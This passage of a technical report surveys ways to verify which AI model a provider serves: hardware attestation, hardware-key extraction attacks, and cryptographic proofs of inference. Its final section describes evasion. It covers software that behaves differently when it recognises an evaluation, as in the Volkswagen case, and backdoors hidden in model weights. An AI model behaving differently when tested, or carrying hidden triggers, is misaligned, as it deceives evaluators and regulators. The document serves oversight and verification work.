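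Agents have more parts to measure. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a prototype for agents whose model, adapters, prompts and tools come from different suppliers. Omega treats each component as untrusted until it has measured it, then combines the measurements into one attested identity for the agent. A protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start in their tests, so Omega runs many agents in one machine, isolates them from each other, and reuses the measurements of parts that don't change. The prototype ran on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, so attesting most of the parts that shape an agent's behavior is at least feasible. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement after it is checked, and they exclude physical attacks.

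### Weights that load after boot

Hardware usually measures what is present when a virtual machine starts. The model's weights are still on disk then, and they are too large to include conveniently in the startup image. The attestation quote therefore shows which serving program started, but not which model it loaded.

Tinfoil deals with this by having the hardware measure two smaller things: the Merkle root of the approved weights and the code that checks every disk read against that root. The checking code is dm-verity, the Linux component described earlier. The quote covers the weights through a chain of hashes:

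```
weights              →  Merkle root, written in the configuration file
configuration file   →  SHA-256 hash, written in the kernel's startup command
startup command      →  measured by the processor and included in the quote
```

An operator might want to replace the weights with a compressed version that is cheaper to run. If the operator changes only the disk, the blocks no longer match the Merkle root, so the reads fail and the model doesn't load. If the operator also puts the new root in the configuration file, the file no longer matches the hash in the startup command. If the operator changes the startup command too, the system starts normally, but the quote contains a different measurement, which the client rejects.

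The operator's remaining option is to publish the new measurement as an approved release. Tinfoil keeps its configuration files in public repositories. For each release, an automated process computes the expected measurements, signs them and records them in Sigstore's transparency log, where anyone can see the change. An on-chain registry could store the same values and make the operator wait before using them.

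This design also protects the copy of the weights in memory, which the disk checks described earlier left out. The operator's software can't reach that copy as long as the TEE and the GPU's protection hold. The remaining danger is that an intruder could exploit a bug in the approved serving program after startup, and the quote would look the same as before.

Anyone can check a public model by downloading the weights, building the package and comparing the Merkle root. Building the package took four minutes for a 183 GB model and a little over 13 minutes for a 554 GB one. With a private model, outsiders can confirm that the root hasn't changed, but they have to trust the developer about which model it represents. They could still link the root to test results if the evaluators had recorded it.

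Tinfoil's attestation also covers routing, which a hash of one server's files can't. The client connects to a router that runs in its own TEE, and the router verifies each model server before sending it any requests. The router's program includes the list of models and the repositories that define them, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. However, the router accepts the latest signed release from each repository, so someone who can publish a release for a model can change what the router accepts without changing the router.

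Tinfoil offers encrypted disks that a customer's program can write to, but the quote doesn't cover their contents. The encryption prevents tampering, though it doesn't stop someone from restoring an older copy. If an agent kept its memory on such a disk, someone could replace that memory with last month's copy and the agent would still pass every check.

### Letting a contract verify the quote

In all of these designs, each client has to verify the quote and trust its own copy of the reference values. A smart contract can instead verify the quote once and publish the result for everyone. *Flashtestations* documents a system that Flashbots built to do this for block builders, which are programs that choose and order the transactions in a blockchain's next block. Users of the Unichain blockchain want evidence that a builder followed the promised ordering rules.

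The builder runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine and creates a signing key that never leaves it. The hardware produces a quote containing the measurements and the key's blockchain address. The builder submits the quote to a registry contract, which has another contract check it against Intel's current certificates. If the quote is valid, the registry records the address.

A separate policy contract reduces the measurements to a workload ID, which stands for one version of the code and its configuration, and checks whether that ID is on the list of approved software. Each entry on the list can include a link to the source code and its exact version. If the build produces identical bytes every time, outsiders can rebuild the program and see whether they get the same ID. After registration, the builder signs a statement about each block, and anyone can confirm that the signature came from approved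 software in a TEE.

The same structure would suit an AI service, but the workload ID would have to cover the configuration file with the Merkle root, as Tinfoil's measurement does. Cost is not much of an obstacle if verification is rare. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which builds on TEEs, estimates that verifying an Intel quote on the blockchain uses four to five million units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. This is roughly 200 times as much as a simple payment uses.

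OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, published an audit of the contracts that it had carried out in August 2025. It found no critical or high-severity problems. The two medium ones, since fixed, included a mismatch over fees: if the quote-checking contract had started charging, the registry could neither have added machines nor removed them. The audit also listed what users have to trust even if the code has no bugs:

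- Whoever can upgrade the contracts can replace their rules, the same weakness as in other upgradeable registries.
- The quote-checking contract, which a separate organization called Automata maintains, has to work correctly.
- Somebody has to report registrations that are no longer valid. Anyone may do this, but the registry doesn't do it automatically.
- The policy contract can't check the block hash that a builder submits against the real block. It confirms only that approved software signed that hash.

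Relying on someone to report invalid registrations would be a particular problem for a compliance check. If Intel withdraws a processor's certificate on Monday and nobody reports it until Friday, the registry keeps listing the machine as valid for those four days. An AI registry could make registrations expire after a day, so that a machine would have to submit a new quote to stay listed.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

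Attestation depends on the processor's keys staying secret. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published two attacks that extracted such keys from Intel server processors. Both attacks required physical access to the machine.

The researchers disclosed WireTap on September 30. The attack affected SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and used equipment that cost less than $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers used a forged quote to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

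TEE.fail followed on October 28 and extended the attack to TDX and to DDR5, the newer type of memory. In *Poster*, a short paper on the attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues again put the cost below $1,000. They bought secondhand parts and argued that a hobbyist could do the same, whereas earlier research had put comparable equipment at around $170,000. They extracted the processor's attestation key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", meaning it wasn't missing any security fixes. With that key they could sign any quote they wanted, for software running without TEE protection.

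Chuang and colleagues then defeated the attestation in dstack, the open-source software behind Phala's hosting service. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Together, these attacks let a program serving a language model pass the processor and GPU checks while running unprotected. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from an application inside a protected virtual machine, but the paper doesn't report forging AMD's attestation.

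The Ritual engineer's essay reports that an on-chain verifier, Automata's contract on a test network, also accepted a TDX quote that the researchers had forged with nonsensical measurements. Flashtestations depends on Automata's contract to verify quotes. A policy contract would reject nonsensical measurements because they wouldn't match an approved workload. But the approved measurements are public, so someone with the key can put those in the quote instead.

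The forged quote carried a valid signature from an Intel-certified key, so the contract had no bug that a developer could fix. An operator who has such a key can put any measurement in a quote, and remote attestation then provides no more evidence than self-attestation.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

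In November 2025, Intel revoked a leaked key that the researchers had used to run an online bot. The bot produced fake quotes signed with this genuine key. A verifier with a revocation list downloaded after November 9 should reject the bot's quotes, but one with an older copy will still accept them. Intel can revoke only the keys it knows about, and someone using a stolen key to hide a change to an AI system would have no reason to reveal the key.

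### Why it matters who owns the machine

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents servers from a cloud company mainly worries about intruders, other customers and flaws in the cloud company's software. To attack the hardware, an outsider would have to get equipment past guards and locked doors. The cloud company could attack it more easily, but Rezabek and colleagues argue that the damage to its reputation would far outweigh anything it might gain.

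An AI company that has to convince a regulator that it hasn't changed a model in its own data center controls physical access to the hardware, so it could extract a signing key itself. The equipment for this costs far less than a single AI server, and one extracted key could sign quotes for many other machines. A quote from the company's own hardware is therefore weak evidence that the company hasn't changed the model, though it is strong evidence that an intruder on the internet hasn't altered the software.

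Such a quote still gives some protection against a dishonest owner. To fake it, the owner would have to carry out a hardware attack, involve employees who might later talk, and keep the key secret. An owner that swapped in a cheaper model just to save money would probably not go that far, but one facing a large fine or the loss of its license might.

The evidence is stronger if the AI company rents its servers, because the company that controls the software doesn't have the hardware, and the two companies would have to cooperate to forge a quote. A verifier also has to consider whether a government could order them to. The Ritual engineer points out that US authorities can demand records from a cloud company and forbid it to tell its customers, though this threatens secrecy more than code integrity.

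The same essay notes that spreading a system over more hosts improves integrity, because a single honest host can expose a result that differs from the others, but weakens secrecy, because each host that holds the secret could leak it. An AI company that guards its weights will be reluctant to give copies to five hosting companies so that they can check each other.

### Signed evidence of who holds the hardware

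An ordinary attestation quote doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data center or somebody's garage. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that users who don't know who operates a machine can't accurately assess the risk of a physical attack.

Cloud companies differ in how much they reveal. According to the Ritual engineer's 2026 essay, evidence from Amazon's Nitro system carries Amazon's own signature, and Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate chain that ends at Microsoft. For TDX virtual machines, Google published its startup firmware but had no signed statement that a given machine was in its data centers, so someone could run the same firmware at home and produce evidence that looked the same. The essay added that Google was reportedly working on a way to link quotes to its own machines.

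Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the TEE's quote with a quote from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Both record the startup of the same virtual machine, so a verifier can check that their measurements agree. This makes it harder to pair a valid TEE quote from one machine with a valid TPM quote from another. Their prototype runs on Google's servers with Intel's TDX. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers for measuring code loaded after startup. If the link between the two quotes fails, the verifier has only an ordinary TEE quote.

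*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines a format for an endorsement, a signed statement from the owner that a particular processor platform belongs to a named organization. Each platform has an identity number that appears in its attestation evidence. The verifier looks for an endorsement with the same number, checks its signature and dates, and reads the owner's name. It then decides whether that owner is acceptable.

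Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as the organization that signs it, which isn't Intel, and that the format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's software makes endorsements last five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. If a cloud company sells a server two years after endorsing it, the endorsement could still count as proof of the company's ownership for another three years, unless somebody resets the processor, which gives it a new identity number, or revokes the certificate behind the signature.

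The bigger difficulty for AI oversight is that an endorsement shows who owns a machine. If an AI company owns its data center, an honest endorsement names the company that the regulator is worried about. The format allows one organization to sign for hardware that another owns, so an independent inspector could sign instead. But a signature from an inspector who visited in January doesn't show whether anyone opened the server in March. The inspector would need seals, cameras or repeated visits, and the endorsement would have to expire soon after each visit.

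Adoption was at an early stage in 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool for creating endorsements, which could extract identity numbers but not yet produce the signed statements. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, which shares its name with Rezabek and colleagues' paper, uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls specific hardware. The essay on permissionless TEEs describes these checks as the only part of the project operating so far. An AI company might have tens of thousands of processors, and the essay expresses doubt that checking them one at a time can work on a large scale.

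In the meantime, many networks that rely on TEEs have restricted who can join. The essay found that every network that published a response to the two attacks already had controls beyond a valid quote or added some afterward. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors that are known to be in secure places. A regulator could do this by listing the identity number of every processor in an inspected data center, so that a key stolen from a processor elsewhere would be useless.

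### A later attack through software

Evidence of custody doesn't help against attacks that require no physical access. In May 2026 Shen and Qin published such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

The attack defeats a protection against old firmware. AMD fixes flaws in its security firmware by releasing new versions, and a verifier needs to know that a quote really comes from a fixed version. AMD therefore gives each version its own signing key, which it derives from a secret root value in the chip by repeated hashing. In simplified form, with versions numbered up to 255:

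```
K(255)   = secret root value
K(v − 1) = H(K(v))
```

Firmware version 10 receives K(10). It can compute K(9) by hashing K(10), but it can't reverse the hash to get K(11). An attacker who takes over an old, flawed version therefore shouldn't be able to sign as a newer one.

This works only if the root value stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted it using software alone, which let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host machine's software and the ability to replace its firmware. A server's operator normally has both, and a skilled intruder might obtain them.

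In May, AMD issued a security notice about part of the attack. According to Shen and Qin, the company replied that no action seemed necessary on the extraction of the root value because the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. That earlier disclosure may not help a verifier much. The usual remedy is to install newer firmware and reject quotes from older versions, but on these processors an attacker can forge a quote that appears to come from the newest version. A cautious verifier would stop accepting SEV-SNP evidence from Milan processors, even from a data center it has inspected.

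## Can outputs be tied to a published set of weights?

Hardware attestation gives a verifier evidence about a machine. Another approach checks whether the published weights could have produced the answer a user received. This check depends much less on who owns the server or whether someone has extracted its signing key, because a forged attestation quote can't make one model's answer match another model's calculations.

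A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses its weights and the text so far to score every possible next token, then usually uses a random number to pick one of the high-scoring ones. Anyone with the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers can check the answer by repeating the calculation or by comparing a few intermediate values with the provider's. A verifier without the weights needs a cryptographic proof, which takes the provider far more computing than generating the answer.

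### Testing the text alone

The easiest check doesn't require the provider's cooperation. A tester sends prompts through the ordinary interface and compares the answers with those of the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Of the 31 commercial endpoints they tested, 11 gave answers detectably different from those produced by Meta's weights. A software bug or a compressed copy of the model could have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat.

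Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated how well the available tests detect several kinds of model substitution. Tests that used only the text were weak against quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and against providers who swapped the model for only some requests. A provider could also evade detection by recognizing benchmark questions and sending those to the real model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens were better evidence, but many services don't reveal them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways for a provider to save money, such as skipping layers or cutting the reasoning short, and concludes that none can be detected from the visible text if the provider does it rarely enough.

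A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch, partly for statistical reasons. As the share of swapped requests falls, the number of test prompts needed grows with roughly the square of the reduction. If 100 prompts are enough to expose a provider that swaps the model every time, catching one that swaps it for a tenth of requests would take around 10,000.

### Repeating the calculation

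A verifier with a copy of the weights can run the prompt again. If the answers always came out the same, this would be a simple and strict test. In practice they often differ, even with the randomness turned off, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step. The order of the steps then affects the result:

```
Add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, keeping three significant digits

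(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004  =  1.00 + 0.004  =  1.00
1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004)  =  1.00 + 0.008  =  1.01
```

A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors, and how it splits the sum can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a result. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and received 80 different answers.

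One remedy is to remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on how many requests run together, though these routines reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek has since reported very little overhead from its own versions. The verifier still has to run matching software, and usually matching hardware.

Exact repeatability would also let two providers check each other. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for settling disputes between two servers that report different results, assuming at least one server is honest. A referee narrows the dispute in rounds until one step of the calculation remains, then checks that step. If each round halves the disputed part, a calculation of seven billion steps takes about 33 rounds, so the referee does very little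 work. But both servers need a copy of the weights, which a company may want to keep secret.

The other remedy is to allow small differences. The verifier runs the provider's tokens through the model instead of generating its own, and compares the scores at each position, so one near-tie doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Processing existing text is also faster than generating it, because the model can handle all the tokens at once.

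Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, show how a verifier might set the tolerance. They gave short token sequences to small Llama and Qwen models, recorded the scores for every possible next token, and added up the differences in scores between two runs. Honest runs differed because they processed the same sequence in batches of different sizes.

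| What changed | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the batch size | At most 4.08 | At most 10.91 |
| One step of fine-tuning | At least 471 | At least 1,090 |
| A very slight compression of the weight matrices | At least 833 | At least 7,223 |
| 8-bit quantization | At least 3,499 | At least 8,746 |
| A different model from the same family | At least 329,096 | At least 643,719 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. The gap between honest runs and altered models is wide enough that the exact choice hardly matters for the changes they tried. But the honest runs differed only in batch size, so a provider with several generations of GPU might need a looser threshold. They tested models with at most eight billion parameters, so a larger model would need its own measurements. Someone could also make a change small enough to fall under the threshold, although it isn't clear how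 much such a change could do.

The protocol is meant for a customer who can't run the model. The customer hides three test tokens in an encrypted prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the real answer, and compares the scores for those tokens with a table that a trusted party prepared earlier. The provider can't tell which tokens are the tests. With a prompt of 100 tokens, its chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 177,000. A provider that skips a single token at random would pass about 97% of the time, but it would save almost no computation.

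The protocol is slow because the provider has to compute on encrypted prompts. With one encryption method, it ran about 15 times faster on Llama-2-7B than the leading cryptographic proof. But Pal and colleagues describe such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so the protocol would still be much too slow for most services.

### Fingerprints of internal values

A provider can also record evidence while it answers. In TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, the server stores the largest activations from the model's last layer in a short record. It uses the largest because rounding rarely changes which ones they are. A verifier with the weights later processes the prompt and answer in one pass and checks that the largest activations match the record within a tolerance.

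The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. A service that generated a million such answers a day would produce around 8 GB of records. It could put them in a Merkle tree and publish only the root, which would prevent it from changing a record after learning which answers a verifier chose to check.

Ong and colleagues reported that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision they tried and raised no false alarms, even when the server and the verifier used different types of GPU. This is strong evidence that TOPLOC detects ordinary substitutions, but weaker evidence that it would detect a change designed to evade it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the check as approximate and statistical, and perfect results on the changes tested don't put an upper limit on how often other changes would pass.

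A fingerprint also shows only which weights processed the text, and different weights may have generated it. A provider could write an answer with a cheap model and then run it through the real one to get a valid record. Song calls this laundering. To detect it, the verifier must check whether the real model would have chosen those tokens. If the provider must use a random seed that it didn't pick, most positions have only one correct token, with near-ties as the exceptions. DiFR, another method Song mentions, does this check by repeating the calculation with the same seed.

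Recomputation and fingerprints both require the verifier to have the weights, the whole prompt and the seed. Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has all three. A regulator or an outside evaluator could have them if the company was willing to provide a copy of the weights.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A cryptographic proof removes the need to share the weights. It has three stages:

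1. The provider computes a commitment, a short value that fixes one exact set of weights, and publishes it. An on-chain registry could store the commitment as a reference value.
2. For each request, the provider repeats the calculation in a special form and produces a proof file.
3. The customer checks the file against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. This takes neither a GPU nor the weights.

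Someone who doesn't have the committed weights, or who uses different ones, has only a negligible chance of producing a file that passes.

A simple case shows how checking a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider reports that C is the product of A and B, where each has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Multiplying them again takes about 125 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

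C r = A (B r)

This takes three much smaller products, about 75 million multiplications in total. If any entry of C is wrong and each number in r is chosen at random from p possible values, the test passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems use very large values of p, so one test is normally enough.

In real systems, the verifier checks a few values that the provider opens from the commitment instead of reading the matrices. The provider doesn't wait for the verifier to send random numbers but computes them by hashing everything it has committed to so far, which prevents it from fitting a false result to numbers it already knows. For steps that aren't multiplications, the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table.

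These proofs use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at p, like the hours on a clock. Solberg warns that a false result can pass if it differs from the true one by a multiple of p, so a system has to prove that its numbers stay within range. A more practical difficulty is that ordinary servers use rounded decimals, so the provider has to replace the model with a whole-number version, which sometimes chooses a different token.

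### FlashProve

For years, such proofs took too much computation to be practical. Anchuri and colleagues put the typical overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. In a talk summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers had reduced this overhead over the previous two years.

FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026), is the largest step so far. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. The model has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the proving work grows with the number used. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports only one earlier proof for this model, which took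 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. With FlashProve, a single request of that length takes about a minute.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give the main measurements:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
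| Proving requests in batches of 24 | 111 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 GPU |
| Proving one request at a time | 17 tokens per second |
| Proof file for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 to 94 times as much |

The time needed to check a proof hardly depends on the number of threads, so an ordinary computer is enough for checking. The obstacle is making the proofs, because a company that proved every answer would need about 70 to 95 GPUs for proofs for each GPU that serves customers. If it proved a random one in 100 answers, proving would take roughly as much GPU time as serving. The company can make the proofs afterward, so customers wouldn't have to wait for them to read an answer.

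The context is limited to 1,024 tokens, which is far too short for most coding agents or long documents. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress".

According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, one of these proofs by default checks a single token, the highest-scoring one to follow the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than having the highest score. Neither setting checks that the provider did random sampling correctly, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply.

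The looser standard is probably necessary for answers from an ordinary server. In FlashProve's tests, the whole-number model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match at every position. A model's predictions are usually more certain on text it generated, so more answers should match in practice, but an honest provider would still fail a strict test fairly often. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number model to customers, if that model's answers were good enough.

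### The proof and the program

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean proofs establish that an honest provider's proofs pass, that false claims fail except with a tiny probability, and that the provider's proofs don't reveal the weights.

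These guarantees apply to the protocol as written in Lean. Pogorelec says the system exists in three versions, in the paper, in Lean and in the running code, and the team doesn't promise that they all agree. Someone has to check by hand that the Lean statements match the intended claims. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only claims that the security theorem covers, and a fast one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. A customer could use the fast verifier every day and rerun disputed proofs on the slow one.

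The prover, the program that produces the proofs, has no formal guarantee. A bug in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so customers don't have to trust the prover. But a bug could cause proofs of true claims to fail or leak information about the weights, and either would harm the developer.

### DeepProve and Sable

Two other systems released in 2026 check whole answers. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every generated token, but on much smaller models. Solberg's Sable also proves that the provider sampled correctly and stopped at the right place. Its random seed depends on a number from the customer, so the provider can't try different seeds until it gets an answer it prefers.

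| | FlashProve | DeepProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Three Qwen models (30 to 32 billion parameters) |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | Every generated token | Every generated token, the sampling and the stopping point |
| Proving speed | 111 tokens per second | 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, 86 for Gemma 3 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for the Qwen2.5 model |
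| Time to check | About 17 seconds | 1 to 3.7 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Does it use zero-knowledge proofs? | Yes | Yes | No |

The speeds come from different models and equipment, so they allow only a rough comparison. DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens per minute when Gailly and colleagues divided the work among several machines.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Sable's proofs lack this property, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits open models, where it has an advantage because its commitment is an ordinary Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the published weights. With a closed model, as with Tinfoil's private ones, outsiders can't check which model the commitment represents. An evaluator who wants test results to apply to later answers must also get proofs for its test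 requests, or confirm with the developer which model the commitment represents.

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the system's own serving software. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the whole-number versions of the two newer Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals. Where the top tokens differ, both may often be acceptable words, so a company might well be able to serve a whole-number version.

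### What the cheaper proofs give up

Proving every step takes a lot of computation, so some schemes check a random sample of the calculation. In Song's FlashProve-Next, the server runs normally, with its usual rounding, and records inputs and outputs at many points. A separate program later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within a rounding tolerance. Each piece starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up from one piece to the next. In calibration tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honestly computed pieces failed.

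The price is a weaker claim. By default, the scheme guarantees to detect errors only if they affect at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, so a provider could substitute 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. As with random checks of a disk, k samples all miss the errors with probability (1/2)^k if half of the pieces are bad. The provider might also rebuild the proof many times in the hope of a lucky sample, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts:

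```
105 samples:   2^64 × (1/2)^105  =  2^−41
```

By default, the design uses three groups of 105 samples. Lowering the tolerance from half to a tenth takes 691 samples in each group and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the default is reasonable because most cheating affects nearly the whole calculation. For example, a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets almost every piece of that answer's calculation wrong. This is a fair argument about providers who cheat to save money, but it is much less reassuring about sabotage, where changing a few tokens might be enough.

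FlashProve-Next also commits the provider to its hidden system prompt, which a commitment to the weights alone would leave out. It doesn't establish that the results from an agent's outside tools are true. The prototype is still slow, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU. The argument that this version hides the weights was also incomplete.

Anchuri and colleagues give up more and save more. The server commits to all of its activations. The verifier picks a random output value and traces a path back to the input, one layer at a time. At each step, it checks that the activation follows from those in the layer before:

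a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_i are the earlier activations, w_ij are the committed weights that connect them to a_j, and φ is a fixed function. Checking isolated points would be less reliable than checking a path, because the researchers found that differences between models typically appear only in the later layers, which a path always passes through.

This reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check detected every model that behaved very differently from the intended one, and several attempts to forge the activations failed. But the security argument covers only models whose behavior differs substantially, so it might not cover a version that answers like the original except for one hidden behavior. The check also reveals some activations and weights, so a company that keeps its model secret couldn't use it in this form.

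### Requests that nobody checks

All of these methods provide evidence about particular answers. A proof that one answer came from the published weights is not evidence about the next answer unless the company couldn't predict which answers the verifier would check. Even proofs for every customer's answer wouldn't cover the company's other uses of its machines, such as running an unregistered model for its own staff or training a new one.

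Razzaq reports that Anthropic hopes regulators could use proofs to confirm that hardware is serving customers, as part of rules to slow AI development. Regulators would also have to account for the hardware's full capacity. If a data center can produce 100 billion tokens a day and its owner proves 60 billion, the remaining capacity might be idle or running a different model. Song notes that a valid proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the calculation, but not which GPU performed it, so the owner could also have produced the 60 billion tokens in another building.

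## Can a developer pass the check and still run something else?

A developer who controls the code, the machines, the update key and the hash comparison can pass the check while running anything, without breaking a hash function or stealing a key. They can register whatever software they want to run, or show inspectors the approved version and run another for everyone else. If outsiders control some of these things, cheating usually takes their help or an attack on the hardware. But the developer may still be able to cheat without either, by hiding bad behavior in software the outsiders approve or by running a copy they don't know about.

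### Software that recognizes the test

The simplest way to pass is to register software that breaks the rules and then run exactly that software. Every measurement is accurate and every comparison succeeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars show that this can work well, although regulators certified the cars and didn't use hashes.

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. The application must include results from published test procedures and describe every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature.

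In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars ran differently during official emissions tests than on the road. In 2006, its employees were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realized they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers, so employees wrote software that recognized the test. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a treadmill-like platform, using a published driving pattern. When the software detected the test, it put the car in a mode that met the limit. On the road it used another mode, in which emissions were sometimes 35 times the standard. Volkswagen described its emission controls to regulators in detail but left out this function.

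Volkswagen's software used sensor readings, including barometric pressure. According to EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles.

Suppose the EPA had published a hash of the approved engine software, and perfect hardware in every car had measured the software each time the engine started. The cars would have matched the hash on the dynamometer and on the highway, because they ran the same code in both places. A car would have failed the check only if somebody had changed that code, for example by removing the function that cheated on the emissions test.

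A test under different conditions exposed the cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, one employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the university's analysis raised the questions that led to the investigation. A week after its violation notice, EPA announced that it would start screening for such software.

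An AI developer could do what Volkswagen did with emissions tests, using code that applies stricter filters when a request resembles a known evaluation or comes from an inspector's account. To detect this, reviewers can check the source code for such conditions, and testers can send unpublished questions through ordinary customer accounts at times the developer can't predict.

The developer then has to keep the function secret from the reviewers and keep employees from talking, which can work for years. Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor essentially told them not to get caught. Regulators didn't learn of it for another nine years.

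### Backdoors in approved weights

Reviewers who read ordinary code might find a condition that detects a test. Weights contain no readable conditions, so a developer can hide behavior there more easily. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

A model with a backdoor behaves properly except when the trigger appears, so even very realistic testing will probably miss it. Volkswagen's cheating was easier to catch because its cars broke emissions rules whenever they weren't being tested, so one realistic drive could expose them. One small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10^18 possible four-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

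Two theoretical results suggest that auditors can't always do better by examining the weights:

- Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights and the training data.
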